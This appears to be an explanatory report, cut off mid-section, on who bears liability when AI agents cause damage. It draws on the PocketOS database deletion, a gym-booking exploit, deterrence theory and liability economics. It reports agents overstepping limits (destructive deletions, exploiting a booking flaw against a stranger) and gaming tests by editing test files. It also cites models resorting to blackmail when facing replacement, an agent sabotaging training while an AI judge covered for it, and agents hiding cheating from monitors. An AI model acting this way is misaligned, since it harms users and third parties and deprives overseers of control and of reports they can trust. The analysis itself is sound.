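# Who pays when an AI agent causes damage

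## AI agents, their errors and the parties who can be made to pay

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as deleting files or making payments, without a person approving each step. A typical agent combines a large language model, the kind of system that runs a chatbot, with instructions and access to tools such as web search, email or a command line. Companies sell ready-made agents, and individuals can set up their own, as PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* explains. Nobody specifies an agent's steps in advance. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, counts this among the main differences between agents and older assistants such as Siri.

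When an employee wipes a company's records, the employer can dismiss the employee, and customers harmed by the loss may be able to sue the employer. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and it owns nothing and loses nothing when it errs. Some people infer a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly bear responsibility for it. The size of any gap depends on what the law and private arrangements demand of the companies that built the agent, whoever gave it passwords and whoever set it a task. Two incidents from 2026 show who these parties are.

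### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The next day, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

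The agent ran into a credential that did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed volumes to be deleted, which Crane says he did not know. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on, and Railway kept the volume's backups in the same volume.

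The newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment processor kept billing them.

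Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on the Sunday, and both men said the data was then restored in about 30 minutes, as Leib reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure. The deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable, according to Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. So the lasting loss was a weekend of disruption and emergency work at PocketOS and a number of small rental firms. Crane's post gives no figure for that loss.

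None of these accounts mentions a payment by Railway, Cursor or Anthropic to PocketOS or the rental firms. Crane had contacted lawyers before Railway recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse a deletion through the API for 48 hours, as they already could on the company's website. Tom's Hardware found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the affair. Cursor's terms of service, as summarized in ConductAtlas' *Auto-Code Execution Risk Assumption*, make the user responsible for data loss from automatically executed code.

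Judging by other customers' experience, PocketOS had no right to the rescue. On 13 April, eleven days before the incident, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee said that such deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, a customer who had wiped a database with a mistaken command asked for the same treatment. The reply, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called the cases "two very different scenarios", because Railway's own API had deleted the PocketOS volume. That distinction has a technical basis, but Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote, and the attention probably helped speed up the rescue.

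Deletions of this kind have continued. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on an agent that removed 48,000 files in a little over 100 seconds, and Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an AI that deleted a year's lecture notes along with the syllabus.

### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News in Australia reported a case in which the person who lost out, unlike PocketOS, had not chosen to use an agent. A man whom the press calls Andrew used OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent program that people connect to a model of their choice, to book his gym classes. Minutes later the agent sent a message that it could book classes well beyond the gym's normal limit (weeks ahead in some accounts, months in others). Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked about moving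 up.

Accounts differ on the wording of that request, which matters for judging Andrew's part. In the security writer Bruce Schneier's retelling, *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), Andrew asked whether it was possible to move to the top. In Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), he asked the agent to do it. The agent found that the booking system did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation held it. It tested this on the customer in first place, and the cancellation went through, leaving Andrew third. He told the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied that it could not, according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*. He then had the agent write to the software provider about the flaw.

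The story rests on Andrew's account and his exchange with the agent, and many readers doubted him because he works for a company that sells AI products. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, issued a notice on the case, but ASD (2026) relies on the ABC's report and does not say that the agency checked it. The notice correctly states that the agent removed a stranger from a waiting list, whereas some later reports had the stranger losing a place in the class. The harm, if it happened as told, was tiny. The case is useful because the stranger had no dealings with Andrew, OpenClaw or the maker of the model, and had no obvious way to learn that an agent was involved. It became public amid disclosures of much more serious incidents, including the intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

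### Who stands around the agent

In this report, the developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product, though often two different companies do these jobs. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work and gives it access and permissions. The user gives the agent its task. A cloud host runs the computers that hold a model or a customer's data. In both cases here, the operator of the system on which the agent acted mattered as much as any other party. A third party is someone the agent harms who has no contract with its developer, deployer or user.

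| Party | PocketOS | Gym | What the party controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Anthropic | Reportedly Anthropic | Training, and what the model refuses to do |
| Developer of the agent product | Cursor | Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator | Tools, standing instructions, when the agent stops for approval |
| Operator of the affected system | Railway | The booking software's provider | What each token or account can do, and whether an action is reversible |
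| Deployer | PocketOS | Andrew | Choice of agent, passwords within its reach, separate backups |
| User | PocketOS | Andrew | The task and its wording |
| Third party | Drivers collecting cars | The customer first on the list | Nothing relevant |

The rental companies do not fit the last row because they had contracts with PocketOS, which gave them at least a possible contract claim against it. The drivers at the counter had contracts only with the rental companies.

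Knowledge matters as well as control, and the two were split between different parties. Railway knew, and had documented, that a deletion through its API was final, but it did not know that a customer's agent was about to send one. PocketOS knew which agent it was running and on what, but by Crane's account did not know what the token could do. Crane and Railway disagree on why. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect a master key, and that customers had asked for years for ones with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab replied that such tokens existed, but conceded that the set-up process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". On either account, the person who created the token could easily misjudge what it allowed, and Railway was the party that could have made the danger clear.

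Developers can observe how an agent behaves across many customers, but not which passwords have been left on one customer's machine. Crane lists earlier cases in which Cursor's agent ran destructive commands against instructions. After one in December 2025, he says, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. Steinberger said of OpenClaw and its security in February 2026 that "It's simply not done yet", a remark that The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) reported six months before the gym story. When that story broke, he shifted attention from the agent product to the model, telling Information Age that any comparable program could have done the same and that the newest models from leading laboratories would usually refuse.

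The Interface brief proposes that liability should follow control. It sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the user keeps most of the liability, and as the agent takes over more of the decisions, liability shifts to the developer. The precedent is British law on self-driving cars. The approach works well for those cars because the passenger controls very little. It fits PocketOS less well, because a single scale of autonomy measures how much the agent did alone and is little help in identifying who gave it dangerous access. The agent chose the deletion with no one watching, which points to the developers. But its power to delete came from a token on the deployer's machine and an unguarded command at the host, and neither developer had supplied those. As the consultant Markus Brinsa notes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026), the agent broke its written rules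 but never exceeded the access it had.

When several companies contribute to an agent's action, an injured person may be unable to prove that any one of them caused the harm. Lawyers call this the problem of many hands. The Interface brief adds that people may not know an agent harmed them at all. These problems could defeat a claim by the customer at the top of the gym's waiting list, but they are mild for Crane, who had the logs, the command and the names of his suppliers.

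### What a consequence is for

This report distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to submit to another court order. A person or company is liable for negligence only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, they can be liable however careful they were. Accountability is a duty to explain an action to someone who can impose a consequence for it. A sanction is a loss imposed on a person or company for what they did, such as damages, a fine, dismissal or prison.

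Crane's exchange with the agent shows why the definition of accountability needs its second half. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane called this a confession. It is an explanation of a sort, but a language model will generate plausible reasons whenever someone asks for them, and nothing in Crane's account independently shows that this guess produced the command. Crane also could not penalize the agent based on its answer. By contrast, Railway's published account came from people with a business to lose, and Crane could move to another provider.

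People want consequences for several reasons. One is compensation, which restores the victim's earlier position as far as money can. Another is deterrence, since anyone who expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* makes this the main case for liability, arguing that it would encourage companies to test and build protections before release. Consequences are also a public way to blame whoever did wrong. Finally, the process that leads to them can force an explanation, which victims often want for its own sake and engineers need to fix the fault.

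A successful lawsuit sometimes compensates the victim, penalizes the careless party and makes the facts public. Other outcomes may achieve only some of this. A fine goes to the state and does not compensate the victim. An insurer can compensate a victim within days, but at little cost to the careless party. A settlement may pay generously but keep the facts secret.

In the PocketOS case, some purposes of liability were met without a court, while others apparently were not. Railway repaired the most serious loss, made a repeat less likely and published an explanation, all apparently without paying damages. The rental firms got their data back but, so far as the accounts show, no compensation for the disruption that Saturday. People blamed different parties. Crane wrote of failures by Cursor and Railway, Cooper spoke of a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, and readers of Tom's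 Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run such a command. In the gym case, the software provider received a warning about its flaw, which may prevent another incident, but the accounts mention no remedy for the customer who lost the place.

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof when he has too few assets to pay what a court awards. An AI agent has no assets at all and cannot be a defendant. Its errors still cause losses, which fall on people or companies. If no law, contract or insurance policy moves a loss, it stays with whoever first suffered it. In these two cases, that was a software company and its customers, and a stranger on a waiting list. Leaving the loss there is also a choice about who pays. The question is which of the parties around an agent should bear the losses from its errors, and in what shares when several of them contributed to the error.

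## Why punishment does not reach an AI agent

Courts, employers and professional bodies all use the threat of loss to prevent harm. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treated the decision to break the law as a calculation. A person offends if the expected benefit is positive and refrains if it is negative, as FindLaw summarizes the rule, so either a likelier punishment or a harsher one can tip the balance. In its simplest form, a threat works when

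gain < probability of punishment × size of punishment.

If someone could make $1,000 from a fraud and has a one in ten chance of being caught, the fraud is worthwhile unless being caught would cost them more than $10,000.

Punishment deters an offender only if the offender has something to lose, can be identified, and still exists as the same offender when the punishment arrives. The offender must also be able to understand the threat and change course because of it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) similarly describes deterrence as working on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh costs and adjust its behavior.

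An AI agent has no assets to lose. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), agents also do not value money or personal freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine, a prison term or reputational damage could deter one. If an agent values nothing that a court can take away, the right-hand side of Becker's inequality is zero, however likely the agent is to be caught. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists other measures a court or regulator could take against an agent: disabling it, removing it from a register, barring it from certain activities, confiscating its assets, modifying it and destroying it. Most of these would prevent that agent from causing more harm, but they would deter it beforehand only if it chose its actions to avoid them.

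It is also hard to say which agent to punish. A language model keeps no memory from one session to the next unless a developer or deployer stores one for it, and a popular model runs in many sessions at once. In the PocketOS case, the offender might be the session that sent the command, which ended long before any court could have acted. It could also be the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was working for other customers at the same time, or Cursor's agent product, which can run on several models. Shutting down the session would harm nobody, while withdrawing the model would mainly harm Anthropic and its customers.

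Persistent identities might help with this. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers systems in which agents keep a permanent identity and other agents refuse to deal with one that is under sanction. Such a system would need a rule on whether the operator of a sanctioned agent may create a new one. If this is allowed, the operator can escape the bad reputation by replacing the agent.

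Identifying the agent was easy for Crane, but not for the customer at the top of the gym's waiting list. Even the company running an agent may not realize that the agent was responsible for an action. Hochberg (2026) notes in *Fixed or just hidden?* that after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI realized that the intruders were its own only when Hugging Face announced the incident. An investigator who traces an action to its source will find an account holder or a company, either of which a court could have punished anyway.

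### Accountability asymmetry

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, describes this mismatch as two loops. In the human loop, a person acts, an institution responds, and the response changes what that person may do in future. People know this in advance, so it affects their decisions before anything goes wrong. In the AI loop, a system acts, people evaluate the result, and engineers adjust the training, the filters or the monitoring. The adjustment may well improve later behavior, but the system had no stake in the outcome when it selected the action, and the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it.

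DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, takes his main example from scientific computing. Someone asks an agent to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the check that revealed the problem, but either change might hide that the physics is wrong. A scientist who did this knowingly would be risking a career. An agent has no career to lose, so even though it may be able to predict that the change will conceal an error, it may still make the change if its training or instructions favor completing the job.

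The paper is an argument and reports no data of its own. It does not measure how much the prospect of punishment improves human operators' conduct, and DeBardeleben concedes that the pressure is often weak and not always fair. It also does not test whether current agents respond to threats. DeBardeleben's claim that most of them lack lasting preferences about their own future is plausible, but an experiment could check it. The borrowed examples mostly concern the paper's remedy, that the process which proposes an action should never be its only approver and auditor. They also show that a second model is a poor check when it has the same disposition as the first. In one simulation by Anthropic, a research agent sabotaged a training run that it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing the record declined to report it because it shared the objection.

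DeBardeleben argues that the pressure punishment can't put on an agent has to come from ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions, independent approval, complete logs and reversible actions. The 48-hour window that Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion is one such measure, and it limits the damage whatever the agent's motives are.

### Training as a form of consequence

One objection is that AI agents already face consequences during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's behavior and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that high-scoring behavior becomes more common. A model penalized for needless deletions would presumably delete less. One could even argue that training does more than prison, because it changes the disposition directly instead of relying on fear.

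DeBardeleben answers that penalties in training are engineering feedback, not a sanction. That is correct by definition, but it does not settle much, because fear of punishment would be unnecessary if training reliably stopped agents from causing harm. The more serious difficulty is that training can penalize only the misconduct that somebody detects.

Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist, examines this with a mathematical model. An agent faces a task that may be impossible to solve honestly. It can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task cannot be solved. A monitor looks for cheating, and the developer withholds the reward whenever the monitor finds some. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating if

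drop in the chance of detection > cost of concealment,

with the cost measured as a share of the reward. Suppose that the monitor catches 80 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of the concealed kind. Hiding is then worth up to half the reward. On an impossible task, where honest work earns nothing, the penalty removes concealed cheating only if the monitor catches nearly all of it. Adding a fine on top of the lost reward makes concealment more attractive relative to open cheating. This is Becker's arithmetic again, except that the training process does the calculating and the agent need not fear anything. Two other responses do better in the model. The developer can repair the flaw that made cheating pay, or can reward honest reports that a task is impossible, although the second requires checks on whether the reports are true.

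The evidence on real models is mixed. Hochberg cites an experiment in which developers penalized a reasoning model each time a second model detected it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated, but its outputs no longer revealed its intent. Yet his reanalysis of published training runs, in which coding models were penalized for text flagged by a deception detector, suggests penalties can help. Large gaps between results on the visible test and the full set of tests, a sign of solutions that only look right, appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty and in 13 of 90 with the heaviest penalty. Hochberg adds that nobody has tested whether his payoff conditions hold for the training of language models.

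Training is a real consequence, and probably a more effective one than a threat, but the developer controls it. Neither PocketOS nor the customers who arrived to collect their cars could retrain Claude. Later training may also undo earlier lessons. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes an experiment to test whether a model that has learned rules of conduct from human feedback still follows them after further training that rewards only finishing the task.

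### The comparison with companies

Legal systems fine companies to influence their behavior, even though companies have no bodies to imprison and presumably feel no fear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) makes a similar case for penalizing AI systems. Critics object that punishment works on people because it thwarts their desires, frightens them and hurts them. The paper replies with a behaviorist account of agency, in which something is an agent if it acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular results, whether or not it feels anything when it fails. On this view, a penalty only has to interfere with the agent's goal to work.

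*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers the extreme case of a very powerful AI that cares nothing for people and wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which it can buy from people or steal. A government might punish theft by fining the AI, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. If these penalties would leave the AI with fewer paperclips than buying the zinc would, it will buy. But the threat has to be credible. If punishing the theft would harm people more than the theft itself, they won't do it, and the AI can predict that. People must also still control something that the AI needs. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* doubts that they would, once such a system could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy.

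A company already meets the conditions for deterrence. It has money, it keeps the same legal identity for years, and a claimant can usually find it. Its owners and managers can change what it does, and they may lose income or their positions if it is punished. Present agents have no comparable resources. The electricity and computing power an agent uses belong to its developer, its deployer or a cloud host, so limiting either would penalize one of those companies. The comparison therefore supports fining those companies, which DeBardeleben accepts as important and often necessary. He observes that nobody tries to hold an autopilot itself accountable, because the law can hold its maker and operator responsible.

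Designers could try to give agents the interests they lack, and some proposals would have them hold assets for this purpose, but the risks are considerable. According to *Governing AI Agents*, an agent that valued its own money could have a conflict of interest with the person it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. DeBardeleben adds that such an agent might hide its defects to keep its authority. *Superintelligence and Law* considers a different approach, based on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that law depends on people accepting rules as obligations as well as on sanctions. An agent designed to treat the law this way would comply even when it faced no penalty.

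### Experiments with threats and fines

Several research teams have tried penalties on language models. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that neither threats nor offers of a tip had any meaningful effect on scores in difficult academic tests, contrary to some popular advice that threats make a chatbot work harder. However, the tests measured performance, and a threat that doesn't help a model solve harder problems could still make it follow a rule more carefully.

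In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents 20 small programming tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. An agent could pass all five only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, or by writing code that broke the specification. In half of the episodes, they added a note that a human auditor would review every file change.

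| Model | Cheated without the auditor note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The planned test covered all of these models except Kimi and Gemini, which Ozer and Nti added later. In that test, the effect of the note was not statistically significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses. The breakdown by model is exploratory, but the differences for GPT-5.6 and Kimi are large. Apparently, only some models respond to the prospect of an audit.

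The researchers also threatened the agents with shutdown, which might have made them cheat more often if they valued their own continuation. The three models that cheated in the planned test did so in 67 percent of episodes with the threat and 68 percent with no pressure. The threat's lack of effect fits the view that an agent has nothing to lose, but Ozer and Nti cite an earlier simulation in which models facing replacement resorted to blackmail, so the result may depend on the setting. Repeated criticism for failure raised the cheating rate among the same three models to 86 percent. A plain instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable worked best. With it, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 episodes.

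*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) reports that mentioning a small, unlikely fine can make models break a rule more often. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company, under an environmental regulation that required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the rule was worded as a command and the prompt mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, compliance by Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent. It returned to 100 percent when a large fine was likely. With a more neutral wording of the rule, the small fine lowered compliance in half of the models.

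The drop occurred because the certified supplier cost $2,400 more, so risking a $2,400 fine that would probably never come was cheaper. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centers by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centers introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. Each combination of model and conditions had at most 25 trials, so the individual percentages are rough, but falls of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

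In this experiment, the company would pay the fine. The assistant had nothing of its own at stake, but its instructions told it to watch costs, and some models evidently weighed the fine on the company's behalf. A penalty on a deployer can therefore influence an agent through the task the deployer sets, and a penalty that is too small can lead the agent to break the law for the deployer's benefit. Other pressures can outweigh the fine. With the neutral wording and the small fine, a user's mention of an urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9 percent or less.

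In a game where players contribute tokens to a common pool, the option of punishing other players raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option slightly lowered AI agents' contributions at every model size tested.

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) simulated a town of ten agents, all using a Grok model, that could intimidate, punch and steal from one another or set fire to buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost points that affected its pay. In the version with the easiest reporting, one agent committed 233 of 272 crimes and received 54 of 57 sanctions. The median gap between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. When the software blocked the harmful actions,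 no crimes occurred.

This is weaker evidence against deterrence than it looks. The main offender had instructions to create conflict, and in its reasoning it counted being reported as more conflict. The expected penalty for a crime was also smaller than the gain. By the researchers' rough estimate, an act of intimidation gained 80 points and a proven report lost the offender 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. The expected loss was therefore about 69 points if every report led to proof, and about 34 if proof depended on witnesses, so a perfectly rational offender would have carried on. The other nine agents did commit fewer crimes when proof was certain, 11 against 28, but they had also been told in their instructions that it was certain, so either the proof or the announcement could be responsible. The researchers designed the record-keeping system they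 were testing, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

These experiments show that some agents sometimes react to the prospect of detection or a fine. But there is little reason to rely on these reactions, because they differ from model to model, can go in the wrong direction, and can change with the wording of a prompt.

### Better conduct without a sanction

Clearly assigning a duty may achieve some of what people expect from punishment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose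 between safety and cost.

Teams chose savings more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was around 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and small for two less capable models. In the records of the runs, agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. This may account for the gaps. Social psychologists call such behavior in people diffusion of responsibility.

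The researchers then had the project manager name one programmer as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of cases caught about 26 points above the ordinary team's, to roughly the level of an agent working alone. Adding a written safety specification brought the increase to 32 points. In a statistical analysis, more testing, more discovery of harm and more attempts to fix it accounted for about three quarters of the safety lead's effect. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety nor having the agents review one another's work reliably closed the gap.

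Nobody threatened the safety lead. A safety officer in a hospital or an engineering firm has a defined duty and a job to lose, so it is hard to tell which one makes the officer careful. Here the duty and the authority to act on it were enough to change the result. However, all the models were Anthropic's, and the lead was less consistent with two of them. A second programming task involved a news recommender that had to trade misinformation against page views. In that task, naming a lead helped only some of the time, and diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap. Deployers can still try this measure immediately. It does not depend on the agent having assets or feeling fear, but it does not help anyone the team harms anyway.

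### Whether a responsibility gap follows

Philosophers were discussing machines that cannot answer for their actions well before language models could use tools. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines would act in ways that nobody could properly be held responsible for. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. The rules of just war require someone to be morally responsible for a decision to kill, and Sparrow held that no one is when the weapon is sufficiently autonomous.

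Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates two problems that can be confused in these arguments. One is a gap in compensation. Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, and a machine that learns may do something its maker could not foresee, which might leave the victim with nobody to claim from. Danaher thinks the law can fill this gap by imposing strict liability or extending vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs. A social insurance fund can also pay the victims.

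The other problem is a gap in retribution, meaning punishment that someone deserves. Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and experiments suggest that they punish in proportion to blame, sometimes even when doing so leaves them worse off. As robots cause more harm, people will want to punish the robots or their makers. A robot lacks the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment. Its makers usually don't deserve it either, because retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, which is more than ordinary carelessness. People will then want to punish somebody when nobody deserves it, and they may pick a scapegoat. Danaher presents this as a mismatch between what people want and what theories of punishment allow, not as a reason to stop building robots.

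Critics mostly attack the claim that no suitable human is left to hold responsible. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem is an abundance of responsibility, with many people answerable for the same harm. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) reduces the supposed gap to older puzzles about many hands and about whether a group can be responsible as a group. Daniel Tigard, Peter Königs and Johannes Himmelreich have also denied the gap or argued that it is smaller than it seems. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that much depends on how independent the machine is. A machine that acted for its own reasons, based on its own experience, would separate its makers from the harm in a way that a tool does not. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues for punishing future robots that can form and revise something like beliefs and values, but an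 agent that starts each session with no memory of the last one is a poor candidate for such punishment.

The PocketOS deletion fits the critics' view better than Matthias's. People at Railway, at PocketOS and, by Crane's account, at Cursor made choices that allowed it to happen, and it is reasonable to criticize them. But those choices look like ordinary carelessness at most, which by Danaher's standard deserves no retribution.

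In their 2024 work, Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant trace the gap to a lack of mutual vulnerability between people and AI systems. The gap is usually attributed to AI systems being opaque and outside anyone's direct control. Vierkant calls this a red herring in the abstract of a lecture published by CETEP, a research center, since people also often act without fully understanding or controlling what moves them, yet still hold one another responsible. Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap*, the page of a doctoral project that the two supervise in Edinburgh, describes the result as a critical imbalance between AI systems and the people they affect. Someone who wrongs a friend or a customer is exposed to that person's anger and may lose their trust. Crane was exposed to what the agent did, but nothing he wrote to it afterwards could harm it. This is close to DeBardeleben's asymmetry,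 seen from the side of the person harmed.

The gap in compensation is a matter of legal choice. A victim may go unpaid today because proof is difficult or a contract excludes the claim, but nothing about AI agents prevents a legislature from making a developer or deployer pay. The gap in deterrence is real for the agent itself, but threatening the company can work instead if the company expects to bear the cost and responds by limiting in advance what its agents can do. PocketOS's suppliers apparently paid nothing, so they may have felt little pressure beyond bad publicity.

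The gap in blame is the hardest to close, but it is narrow. It arises when an agent causes serious harm even though everyone involved took reasonable care or was careless only in an ordinary way. Strict liability would still compensate the victim, but nobody would deserve to be punished, so any legal reform that punished someone would be unfair.

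## How the choice of who pays changes the care that is taken

A rule that makes one company pay for all of an agent's errors may leave the other companies involved with the agent no reason to prevent them. Economists compare such rules by adding the money spent on precautions to the expected loss from the accidents that still happen, and they prefer the rule with the smallest total. They give less weight to compensation, largely because lawsuits are an expensive way to deliver it. Steven Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that legal costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. He argues that if liability did nothing to reduce risk, it would be better to compensate victims through insurance alone.

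### The Hand formula and the cheapest cost avoider

The best-known rule for deciding how much care is enough comes from a case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a pier in New York with five other barges moored outside her. A tug's deckhand and a harbormaster carelessly readjusted her lines while making room to move another barge. All six barges broke loose, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the bargee, whose job was to look after her, had left 21 hours earlier, and nobody else was on board to notice the leak.

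The appeal was the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was also at fault. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L.

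The court did not assign numbers to these quantities. It held only that in a crowded wartime harbor, it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, and the companies responsible for the tug and the harbormaster a third each.

Economists now compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it prevents, since few precautions remove a risk completely. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's logs and risk assessments as evidence that its developer had signs of a danger and ignored them.

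The formula requires a court to work out what a precaution would have cost and achieved. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed leaving that calculation to the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can avoid the loss at the lowest cost. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) proposed a strict liability test in which the court asks who was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison. That party pays for accidents and can choose its own precautions.

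### A worked example

In an invented example, an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a third party a $100,000 loss. The developer can reduce the chance to 1 percent by making the agent stop before destructive commands, which costs $300 a year. The deployer can reduce it to 0.5 percent with narrower permissions and separate backups, which cost $900.

| Who takes care | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Cost of care | Total |
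|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Developer | 1% | $1,000 | $300 | $1,300 |
| Deployer | 0.5% | $500 | $900 | $1,400 |
| Both | 0.25% | $250 | $1,200 | $1,450 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here, although the deployer's precaution would prevent more accidents. Once one of them has taken care, the other's precaution costs more than it saves. The deployer would spend $900 to prevent another $750 of expected loss, and the developer would spend $300 to prevent another $250.

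Now suppose that both can pay any damages, that each knows the figures, and that they make no deal with each other.

| Who is liable | Who takes care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | $2,000 |
| The developer, strictly | Developer | $1,300 |
| The deployer, strictly | Deployer | $1,400 |
| Both, strictly, for half each | Developer | $1,300 |
| Anyone who omits a precaution in the cheapest combination | Developer | $1,300 |
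| Anyone who omits a precaution that would be worthwhile if the other party did nothing | Both | $1,450 |

A strictly liable deployer spends $900 on care because this saves it $1,500 in expected damages, while the developer spends nothing. Splitting the damages equally works better. The developer then spends $300 because this saves it $500, and the deployer spends nothing because its $900 would save it at most $750. Any split that puts more than 40 percent on the developer has the same effect.

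The last two rows are both negligence rules. If the court considers the two parties together, it demands care only from the developer. But if it considers each party as though the other had done nothing, it will find both precautions worthwhile, and both parties will take them to escape liability. Together they will then take more care than the risk justifies, so a court that applies the Hand formula to an agent has to consider the precautions others have already taken.

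### When bargaining corrects the rule

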